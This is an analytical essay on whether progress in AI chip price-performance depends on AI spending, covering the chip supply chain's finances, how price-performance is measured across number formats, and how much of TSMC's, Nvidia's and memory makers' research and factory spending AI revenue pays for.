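# Does progress in AI chip price-performance depend on AI spending?

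## How AI chips are made and paid for, and why AI revenue might matter

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. A dollar spent on accelerators buys more computation each year. The usual measure is price-performance, which is the computation per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys at a stated number format. AI developers have much more computing power than they had five years ago, both because price-performance has risen and because they spend far more money.

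Nvidia, its manufacturers and their suppliers pay for research and factories largely out of sales, and a growing share of those sales goes to AI companies. If AI companies bought less, the chip firms would have less to invest, and chips might improve more slowly. But chips improved for decades before AI companies were major customers, with money from personal computers, games and phones, so it is far from certain that progress depends on AI spending.

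A fall in AI spending could affect the technology frontier (the best chip that anyone can manufacture), the number of chips produced, and the price buyers pay in different ways. It could reduce both production and prices within a year, while the frontier kept advancing for several years on research that firms had already done.

### From design to data center

Nvidia designs accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its gross margin, the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it, was 74.8%. Of each dollar of sales, about 25 cents went on making the product, 8 cents went on operating expenses, and 67 cents remained as operating profit. Operating expenses, which include research and development (R&D), selling and administration, totaled $9.2 billion,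 so Nvidia spent at most that much on R&D. Because Nvidia owns no chip factories, its capital expenditure (capex, meaning spending on factories and equipment) is small compared with that of companies that do.

The factories depend on ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. ASML spends mainly on R&D and recovers the money when chipmakers buy its machines, so its revenue is other firms' capex. It can wait a long time for those sales. C.C. Wei, who runs the chip manufacturer TSMC, plans to start using ASML's newest type of machine, High-NA EUV, only in 2030, when he expects it to be affordable enough for mass production, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October results call.

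TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). Its cost structure is the opposite of Nvidia's. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $40.2 billion and its capex was $15.7 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Operating expenses, including R&D, were 7.8% of revenue, or about $3.1 billion. TSMC therefore spent about five times as much on buildings and machines as on research, sales and administration together. On the same call, it raised its 2026 capex budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced manufacturing processes and most of the rest for packaging, testing and specialty chips.

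An accelerator also needs memory close by, because it can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. These firms own their factories, so they have heavy capex as well as R&D, and they also sell memory for phones and computers. The memory and processor supply chains overlap, because TSMC's 3-nanometer lines make some of the "base dies", the logic chips at the bottom of an HBM stack. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory together. TSMC already produces packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and 张 reports that it is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. Larger packages can put more computation in one product without any change in the transistors.

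The buyers are at the end of the chain. Nvidia's data center revenue in the latest quarter included $60.1 billion from hyperscale companies, which operate the largest data centers, and $47.5 billion from other AI clouds, industry and enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia pays part of this money to TSMC, which spends part of its revenue on capex. Part of that capex goes to ASML and pays for its research.

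A fall in purchases would pass up the supply chain in the same stages, with delays. During the quarter, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about thirteen times what it cost to make its products in those three months. These commitments give suppliers some protection, but contracts this large tend to become negotiable when the customer's own orders fall sharply.

### Nodes, factories and lead times

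A node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology. TSMC calls its recent ones N3, N2 and A14. The numbers in node names once gave the size of a feature on the chip, but they no longer do. The newest node in production is called the leading edge. A new node gives chip designers some mixture of higher speed, lower power use and higher transistor density, which is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. For A14, TSMC promises 10% to 15% more speed than N2 at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% higher density. N2 entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC has scheduled volume production of A14 for 2028.

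A new node replaces older ones slowly. In the second quarter of 2026, N2 made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for N3 and 33% for the generation before N3.

Building a factory, or fab, usually takes two to three years, part of which goes to installing and tuning the machines. TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, more than a year later. TSMC can be faster on a site where it already runs fabs. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028.

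Developing the node takes much longer. Wei said that it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. Counting back from 2028, work on A14 began around 2021 to 2023, before the AI boom or in its first months. AI revenue from 2026 came too late to pay for that early research, but it can pay for the fabs that will make A14 chips and for research on later nodes. If AI buyers pulled back in 2027, A14 would be nearly ready, so any cuts TSMC made to research would affect the nodes of the early 2030s.

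Capex can also rise without advancing the frontier. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target for that node, but in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan to meet demand from AI. N3 has been in production since late 2022, so these fabs will add many chips but will not move the frontier, even though they count as investment in "advanced" technology.

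### The argument for dependence

Chip shares have fallen sharply, but chip sales have not. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, reports that the PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 6.4% on 4 December 2026 and closed about 36% below its June record, and relays a press report that OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was 103% higher than a year before, and the company expects about $130 billion in the current quarter. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC said on 15 October, before chip shares fell in November, that it saw no sign of weakening demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. An AI slump, in the sense that matters for investment, is a fall in spending on AI chips and data centers that lasts at least several quarters. These sales figures show no such slump so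 far, but investors are worried about one.

The case that such a slump would slow down chip progress has four premises:

1. AI revenue pays for most investment in leading-edge chips.
2. Chip firms cut research and capex when their revenue falls.
3. Lower research and capex slow technical progress.
4. Slower technical progress means smaller yearly gains in price-performance.

If all four steps hold, an AI slump would make price-performance grow more slowly. The reasoning is reasonably sound, but each step can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

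TSMC gets 66% of its revenue from high-performance computing, but that category includes ordinary processors as well as AI accelerators, and smartphones still bring in 22%. Wei said that the schedule for building TSMC's new Arizona fabs "will depend on the market situation", which suggests that the company would build more slowly if demand weakened. Research spending may respond less to a fall in revenue. Nvidia's operating expenses grew by 57% over the past year while its revenue grew by 103%, and a budget that grows more slowly than sales may also shrink more slowly when sales fall.

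The link from investment to progress covers two kinds of spending with different effects. Cancelling an N3 fab reduces the number of chips made, while cancelling a research program may prevent a new node from being developed. The last premise also leaves out the seller's margin. Three quarters of Nvidia's price is above the cost of making the product, so a price cut could give buyers more computation per dollar even in a year without technical progress.

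In a hypothetical example, AI buyers supply 60% of the chip firms' revenue and halve their purchases, so revenue falls by 30%. The firms then cut research spending by half that proportion, 15%. If the research elasticity (the percentage change in the rate of technical progress for a 1% change in research spending) is 0.5, technical progress slows by 7.5%, and a yearly improvement of 20% becomes one of 18.5%. Hardly anyone would notice that change, even though all four premises are true here. Larger cuts and a higher elasticity could make the loss severe, so accepting the premises settles very little without estimates of these quantities.

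In *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025), a commentary for *Fortune*, Rakesh Kumar argues that "advanced chipmaking will become unsustainable" if the economic promise of AI fades and nothing else persuades people to invest. Kumar is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois. A new manufacturing process takes billions of dollars to develop and a new plant can take tens of billions, he writes, and chipmakers pass all of this on to customers. He argues that customers outside AI are not keen to pay more, because the advanced features of AI processors are of little use to them. In his view, AI postponed a problem that was coming anyway, because manufacturing costs were rising while performance gains shrank.

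Kumar leaves room for some other source of demand, and he suggests shared research and cheaper design methods as ways for the industry to survive a slowdown. In July 2025 he feared a bust because he took reports of cancelled GPU orders and disappointing models as signs that AI growth was stalling, but Nvidia's revenue has since doubled. This doesn't refute his conditional claim, but he gives no figures for how much investment other customers would support. TSMC reports strong interest in A14 from smartphone customers as well as AI ones, which is at least some evidence against the idea that only AI buyers want the newest technology.

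A different route to the same worry came up in a forum discussion about how fast AI can keep scaling. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, treats the computing power of the largest training systems as a product of two factors:

computing power = money spent × price-performance

He argued that spending could not keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, total computing power can grow only through better price-performance. He calculated that, at the long-run price-performance trend of about 1.4 times a year, it would take about 22 years to repeat the roughly 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028.

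Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected in the comments that the second factor depends on the first. He supposed that sustaining the rate of improvement takes exponentially growing research spending and researcher hours. On that assumption, if total spending on chips levels off, so does research spending at Nvidia and elsewhere, and "hardware efficiency gains drop to near zero". When another commenter answered that transistor density was still rising steadily, Todd replied that growing investment drives that trend too, and that most of the investment would from now on come through AI chips. He allowed that mobile phones and other products might support enough research to keep density growing. If price-performance grew 1.2 times a year instead of 1.4, Nesov's 22 years would become about 42.

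Todd's trigger is much milder than the bust Kumar has in mind. It is a plateau, in which AI chip spending stops growing but does not fall, so Todd does not need the premise that firms cut research when revenue drops. He instead needs a stronger version of the premise about research and progress. On a plateau, the same number of engineers would have the same budget the next year. For their work to yield almost no progress, each improvement would have to be far harder to find than the last, and Todd gives no evidence that difficulty rises so steeply.

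Nesov answered that he used the long trend as an anchor, something concrete to adjust predictions around, and did not claim great confidence in it. He pointed out that Moore's law kept going even though people always found it hard to name in advance what would sustain it. In another comment under the post, he was wary of singling out "one-time" factors, since they probably make up much of the trend. He accepted that a stall in price-performance would make the slowdown worse than he had projected, but doubted that spending would level off completely while AI adoption was still growing.

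Anchoring on the historical trend is a reasonable response to someone who predicts that engineers will run out of ideas, but a weaker response to Todd. Investment in chips mostly grew during the decades the trend covers, so the trend provides little evidence about what happens when that growth stops, except from the few downturns.

Nesov also raised the possibility of an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. He was tentative because experience had not been an obvious cause of recent gains. If it did become one, a plateau would slow the fall in costs gradually, unlike Todd's sudden halt. If yearly output has been doubling every year, cumulative production equals about two years of current output. If output then stays flat, the next doubling of cumulative production takes two years, the one after it four, and the one after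 that eight. Costs would keep falling well into the second decade of the plateau, though a little more slowly each year.

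## What hardware price-performance measures and what has raised it

Analysts usually calculate price-performance from a chip's peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication:

price-performance = peak FLOP/s ÷ purchase price in constant dollars

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a typical published series, counts operations on 32-bit numbers, adjusts purchase prices to 2024 dollars with the US consumer price index, and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Counting 4-bit operations, or using hourly rental prices or the cost of a whole data center, would give a different level and often a different trend.

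### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. Halving the bits makes each number less precise but usually doubles how many numbers the chip can process per second.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs. The newest, the B300 of 2025, reaches 1,125 trillion operations per second in FP32, 2,250 trillion in FP16, 4,500 trillion in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4. At $55,000, the highest price in the paper's data, the B300 provides about 20 billion operations per second per dollar in FP32 and 255 billion in FP4.

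"FP32" has two meanings. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of what AI models need. The tensor cores' "32-bit" format, TF32, actually has 19 bits, but Del Sozzo and colleagues count it as FP32. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the same generation of chip at 80 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, about one fourteenth of Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure.

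Advertised speeds sometimes also assume "sparsity", meaning that at least two of every four numbers are zero. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some of these zeros, which doubles their theoretical speed. Many AI models don't have that many zeros, so the figures here exclude the doubling unless otherwise noted.

### Purchase prices, rents and data centers

Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its best data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. By its estimates, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. A dollar spent on an H100 therefore bought about 15% more computation in 2025 than in 2023, so the chip's price-performance improved without any change in its technology.

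Rents vary far more. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) lists three cloud providers that charged $3.50, $5.89 and $14.00 an hour for the same chip, Nvidia's B200. A B200 running at its peak FP16 speed does about 8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a dollar of rent buys about 2.3 × 10^18 operations from the cheapest provider and a quarter of that from the most expensive. Rent also pays for electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, and it can change from month to month with the supply of idle chips, so a fall in rents is poor evidence of better technology.

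A chip also needs a server, a network, a building and power. Suppose chips are 60% of a data center's cost and their price-performance doubles, while everything else costs as much per unit of computation as before. The cost of a given amount of computation then falls from 100 to 70, so the price-performance of the whole data center improves by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2.

Price-performance seems to have improved roughly as fast for whole data center systems as for chips alone. Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, put the all-in cost of a large H100 system at about $45,000 per chip and that of its successor, the GB200, at about $55,000 per chip, for about 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Assuming the two systems are two years apart, he calculated that price-performance improved 1.42 times a year. Figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) imply a somewhat lower rate of about 1.3 times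 a year. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year, while their performance grew 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's report on the same dataset of more than 500 machines.

### How fast price-performance has grown

In 2022 Epoch AI combined two older datasets to cover 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). Among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable AI models, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the small sample made the interval wider, from 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch suspected that part of the faster trend came from AI researchers buying better GPUs over time, and considered about 2.5 years more reliable.

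Epoch AI has since built a dataset of over 180 accelerators, including chips that developers used to train notable models and chips that manufacturers clearly made for that purpose. For one price series built on such data, Epoch AI divides the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and its internal network. Rahman (2024) finds that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

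Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT, studied only Nvidia's data-center GPUs, from 2007 to 2025, because most firms that use AI use these chips. They fitted exponential trends and found that FP16 performance per chip grew 62% a year and release prices rose 15% a year, so FP16 performance per dollar grew 41% a year. FP32 performance per dollar grew 31% a year. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which would raise both per-dollar growth rates by a few percentage points.

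Epoch AI's newest measurement covers 24 accelerators sold from 2023 through 2025, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. To compare chips with different number formats, Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so doubling a chip's speed only by halving the bits does not raise its score. On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This growth rate is now the headline figure in Epoch's *Trends in AI*.

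| Source | Chips and period | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Rahman | Epoch's AI hardware data, to 2024 | Leading AI chips | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32, including TF32 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years |
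| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 performance per chip grew 51% a year, while Epoch's data gave 28%, but their growth rates for performance per dollar differ by only one percentage point. Nvidia's data-center chips gained performance faster than other chips, but they also became more expensive, so dividing by price removes most of the gap.

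The MIT figure for FP16 is higher than Epoch's 30% mainly because of tensor cores. Epoch tracks ordinary and tensor arithmetic as separate trends, so neither trend includes the jump between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues join them into a single series because the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip. For years before 2016, when Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits, they also use the FP32 speed as the FP16 speed, so their FP16 trend includes one halving of precision. The single series is better for a buyer who wants to run AI models, but it is less useful for judging how much progress will continue, because it mixes a steady trend with a one-time jump.

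The 49% figure has a different weakness. It mostly reflects one product change, the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and B300. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers made that switch. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The average also moves when people change what they buy. Epoch prices Google's TPUs at what Google pays to have them made, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit, so a shift of spending from Nvidia to Google would raise the average even if neither company improved anything. For reasoning about a decade, 30% to 40% a year is a safer baseline than 49%.

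### Huang's law

Nvidia claims much faster progress. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has had several versions. In 2022 Epoch took it to mean a 25-fold improvement every five years and found that it greatly overstated the price-performance trend. At a trade show in 2024 Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200.

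Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison uses only five chips or chip generations and changes the number format between them. The P100 figure is for FP16, while the B200 figure is for FP4 with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for another factor of two. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The B200 also has two large pieces of silicon (dies) where the P100 had one, and it costs several times as much. These objections don't make Nvidia's numbers false, but the numbers measure the performance of the fastest chip available rather than performance per dollar.

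More careful comparisons can have the same problem. In Epoch's overview of AI chips, the H100, at $34,000, provides seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, at $5,700. That figure is consistent with comparing the H100's speed in FP8, an 8-bit format, with the P100's in FP16, a 16-bit format. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a reference list from a chip research firm, puts the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. Using 16 bits for both chips reduces the gain to about nine times in six years, or 1.43 times a year, which is close to the long-run trend.

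### Density, design and area per dollar

Price-performance at a fixed number format is the product of three quantities:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per area × FLOP/s per transistor × area per dollar

Transistors per area is transistor density. FLOP/s per transistor depends on the chip's design, including how much of the chip does arithmetic and how much of the time it is in use. Area per dollar is how much finished silicon a buyer gets per dollar, so it depends on the costs of manufacturing, packaging and memory, and on the seller's profit. The equation is true by definition, because the transistors and the area cancel out, but it is useful because each quantity has its own causes.

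A commenter on Nesov's post estimated that density had improved by a factor of about 1.25 a year and design by about 1.1, for a combined factor of 1.375. If price-performance grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, area per dollar must have grown by about 1.02, so silicon became only slightly cheaper. On these figures, density accounted for about two thirds of the progress, which would make price-performance depend heavily on research by TSMC and ASML.

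Data on recent nodes do not support a 1.25-fold yearly gain in density. *The pace of progress 4 years later* puts the gain from TSMC's N3 generation at about 35%, or roughly 12% a year since the generation before it. For N2, SemiAnalysis reports a gain of just over 15%. With the 20% or so that TSMC promises for A14, density would rise by about 38% between N3 in late 2022 and A14 in 2028, or about 6% a year. TSMC's figures are for a standard mix of circuits, and a real accelerator can do better or worse, but not by enough to explain the gap between 6% and 25%.

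The commenter's estimate that density and design together raise performance per unit of area by about 35% a year may also be too high. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found almost the same rate, 36% a year, for FP16 performance per chip. Chips have grown larger, so performance per unit of area must have grown more slowly than performance per chip.

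If density grows 1.06 times a year and design 1.1 times, price-performance can grow 1.4 times only if area per dollar grows 1.2 times. Area per dollar also rose when buyers moved from the H100 to the GB200, and it accounted for most of the largest recent jump in price-performance. The GB200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the H100, but it uses two dies, each roughly as large as the H100's single die. Performance per area, which reflects better transistors and circuits, therefore rose only about 1.25 times. By Epoch's estimates, the GB200 delivered about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought in the same quarter. The remaining factor of about 1.5 came from area per dollar, because Nvidia sold twice the silicon for about 1.3 times the price.

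Accelerators don't use the newest node, however. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4NP process, from the generation before N3. So in 2025 Nvidia still had a density gain of about 1.55 times to come from N3 and N2 together, and TSMC had already done the research for both.

### Gains that run out

Lower numerical precision has been one of the largest sources of progress, and it is nearly exhausted. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together make a chip about eight times as fast. Spread over ten years, that is a factor of 1.23 a year, on top of other improvements. Only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit, and each reduces accuracy and requires extra work to convert a model's numbers. According to Epoch's overview, developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. If computation per dollar grew 1.7 times a year with falling precision, it would grow about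 1.4 times a year without it, whether or not AI spending slumped.

The B300 got some further benefit from FP4 because its FP4 speed is 3.1 times its FP8 speed, while the usual ratio is two. Epoch's bit-adjusted measure therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of number format. US export rules use the same measure and take a chip's highest score across formats. The B300 scores 56,000 in FP4 and 36,000 in FP8 or FP16, so a developer who needs 8 bits gets about a third less than the top score implies.

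Tensor cores were another one-time gain. Together with the first FP16 circuits, they raised FP16 performance roughly tenfold around 2016 and 2017. Later versions handle larger blocks of numbers, which continues to improve performance, but by less. Epoch made a similar split when it introduced its hardware database. It found that raw operations per second had grown about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and lower precision added the rest.

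Nvidia has also freed space on its chips by shrinking circuits that AI doesn't need, though it can free that space only once. The B300 has very little hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, and a rival AMD chip from the same year is about 63 times as fast at it. Top chips also draw more power, up from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. The price of a chip doesn't include the electricity and cooling, which data centers pay for separately.

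Density can improve repeatedly, within physical limits. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2021 argument that engineers could probably raise density by another factor of 20 to 100. If density grew 25% a year, it would reach those limits in 13 to 21 years. At 6% a year, it would take more than 50. Cost and technical difficulty are therefore likely to slow density growth before it reaches physical limits.

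Area per dollar can rise because manufacturing gets cheaper and defects fall, which can continue for a long time, or because a seller gives up its profit margin, which can happen only once. The commenter expected price-performance to keep growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year until 2045, but part of that growth was a one-time factor of four from shrinking Nvidia margins, equivalent to 7% a year over 20 years.

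Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that Nvidia's recent rates will continue, because lower precision and multi-die chips may soon yield smaller gains. Nesov's caution about one-time factors applies here, since someone in 2015 could have listed the gains that were running out but would not have foreseen tensor cores. Still, progress could slow after 2026 solely because such techniques are exhausted, and if this coincided with an AI slump, observers might wrongly blame the slump.

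### Memory

FLOP/s per dollar doesn't account for a chip's memory capacity or its bandwidth, the amount of data it can move each second. A chip needs enough memory to hold a model and enough bandwidth to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. When an AI model writes text, the chip must read much of the model from memory for each new word or piece of a word, so bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

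Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity and bandwidth each grew 23% a year across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, compared with 62% for FP16 arithmetic. Per dollar, capacity grew 9% a year and bandwidth 8%. At those rates, capacity per dollar doubles in about eight years and bandwidth per dollar in about nine, while FP16 arithmetic per dollar doubles in two. HBM made memory much faster from 2016 on, but it also made chips more expensive, so it improved bandwidth per dollar only modestly.

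Customers pay more to rent chips with more memory and bandwidth, which FLOP/s per dollar doesn't measure. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, lists the H100 at $2.00 an hour and the H200 at $2.60. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and 43% more memory bandwidth. Customers rent the H200 even though it provides almost a quarter fewer FLOP/s per dollar.

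The imbalance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth grew mostly before 2022. In 2016 the P100 did about 26 FP16 operations for each byte it could read from memory, while the H100 does about 295. The B300's ratio is about the same as the H100's because its bandwidth grew as fast as its FP16 arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* also reports that bandwidth grows by a factor of two to three per chip generation, though the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. Memory on the processor itself is also improving slowly. TSMC and Intel claim that their newest nodes fit just under 20% more of it per unit of area, after several years with very little gain.

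A measure that included memory could show faster recent progress than FLOP/s does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarizes a new index that combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. It estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Both figures cover the same kinds of purchases, so the agent capacity a dollar buys probably grew much faster than the FLOP/s it buys. One year is too short to establish a trend, but the difference suggests that designers have shifted their effort toward the parts of the system that had fallen behind.

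### Who controls each part

TSMC determines transistor density, using ASML's machines. Because process nodes take so long to develop, a slump in AI spending would affect density last, and a short slump might not affect it at all.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon control the design of their chips. Nvidia released Blackwell in 2024 and an improved version in 2025, so a cut to design budgets could affect products within two or three years. Lower precision also depends on AI developers, because a fast FP4 circuit is useless until someone finds a way to run models accurately in 4 bits, and that work happens at the companies whose spending would be falling.

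Area per dollar depends on several firms. TSMC sets wafer prices and works to reduce defects, packaging plants join the dies, and the chip designer sets its profit margin. These prices can change within months, so a slump in AI spending would affect area per dollar first, probably in buyers' favor.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron control most of the progress in memory. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch, and its scarcity was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. A slump would end the scarcity and make HBM cheaper, but high HBM prices help the three companies pay for new factories and the next generation of HBM.

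## How much chip research and factory building AI revenue pays for

The first premise of the argument for dependence is that AI revenue pays for most investment in leading-edge chips. This is clearly true of Nvidia and is becoming true of the memory makers. It is less clear for TSMC, which develops the nodes, because TSMC still sells many chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

AI's share of a firm's revenue can differ a lot from the share of its research that would disappear without AI. Research is a small expense for most of these firms, so a firm could lose most of its AI sales and still afford all its engineers. Factories cost far more, and a firm that lost its AI sales would also have less reason to build them.

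### The accounts

NVIDIA (2026) reported $7.1 billion of R&D and $2.7 billion of capex in the quarter to July 2026. TSMC's figures cover all of 2025. The figures for the other four companies are from annual results for 2024 or 2025, before the memory price increases of 2026, so they are a better guide to proportions than to current size. Percentages in brackets are shares of revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue | AI share | R&D | Capex |
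|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | About 92% (data center) | $7.1 billion (7%) | $2.7 billion (3%) |
| TSMC, 2025 | NT$3,809 billion | High teens (accelerators only) | NT$246 billion (6%) | NT$1,272 billion (33%) |
| Micron, year to August 2025 | $37.4 billion | About 27% (HBM and other AI server memory) | $3.8 billion (10%) | $13.8 billion (37%) |
| SK hynix, 2024 | ₩66 trillion | About 30% by the end of the year (HBM) | ₩5 trillion (7%) | ₩16–18 trillion (about 25%) |
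| Samsung Electronics, 2024 | ₩301 trillion | Small, because it includes phones and televisions | ₩35 trillion (12%) | ₩54 trillion (18%) |
| ASML, 2024 | €28.3 billion | Indirect, through chipmakers' capex | €4.3 billion (15%) | €2.1 billion (7%) |

Revenue growth has added little to R&D budgets. In the July quarter, Nvidia's revenue rose $49.5 billion from a year earlier and its R&D spending rose $2.8 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with less than 6 cents of extra R&D. At TSMC in 2025, each extra dollar of revenue came with about 5 cents more R&D and 35 cents more capital spending. If the same ratios held when revenue fell, TSMC would cut spending on factories much more than spending on R&D.

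The memory makers' AI shares are certainly higher now than in the table. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that the company's supply commitments had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, "primarily for memory procurement". A Korean news report, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), attributes the total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The increase was more than four times Micron's revenue for its 2025 fiscal year, although the three suppliers share it and will deliver over several years.

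Nvidia also pays more for each unit of memory. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. A drop of three percentage points would cost Nvidia about $4 billion a quarter. If most of that goes to the memory makers, they would gain more in one quarter than Micron spent on R&D in fiscal 2025.

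The shortage of memory for AI chips also raises the price of ordinary memory, because the same companies make both and can shift capacity between them. Phone and PC makers pay more as a result. AI's share of sales therefore understates how much memory makers depend on AI, since a slump in AI demand would also lower the prices they get from other customers.

ASML sells machines to chipmakers, so the share of its revenue that comes from AI depends on how much of their capital spending AI demand explains. In 2024 its revenue depended only partly on AI, since more than a third of its sales went to China, where chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines and mostly produce older types of chip. But ASML could absorb a smaller fall in sales than Nvidia could. At a gross margin of 51%, a fall in revenue of about 60% would leave ASML's gross profit too small to cover its roughly €5.5 billion of R&D, selling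 and administrative costs.

### Why TSMC's "HPC" is wider than AI

TSMC groups its revenue by the kind of product its chips go into. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing (HPC) brought in 68% of revenue, smartphones 21%, internet-connected devices 4%, cars 4% and consumer electronics 1%, according to 张. HPC includes processors for laptops and desktop computers, game consoles, ordinary servers and network equipment as well as accelerators, although commentators often treat the HPC figure as TSMC's AI revenue.

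TSMC's management said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, when high-performance computing (HPC) was already more than half. The accelerator figure leaves out some AI spending, because many general-purpose processors and networking chips also go into AI data centers. C.C. Wei told analysts in October that AI agents were creating new demand for general-purpose processors and that demand for networking chips was growing.

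Nvidia's costs provide a rough check on AI's share of TSMC's revenue. Nvidia spent about $29 billion on making the products it sold in the quarter to October 2026, including memory, networking equipment, packaging and assembly as well as TSMC's wafers. If a third of that went to TSMC, Nvidia's products accounted for about $10 billion of TSMC's $46.7 billion of revenue, or 21%. If half did, they accounted for 31%. Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD would add to this, as would processors and networking chips for AI data centers. An AI share of 25% to 40% seems plausible for late 2026, though the true figure depends on which chips TSMC would count as AI.

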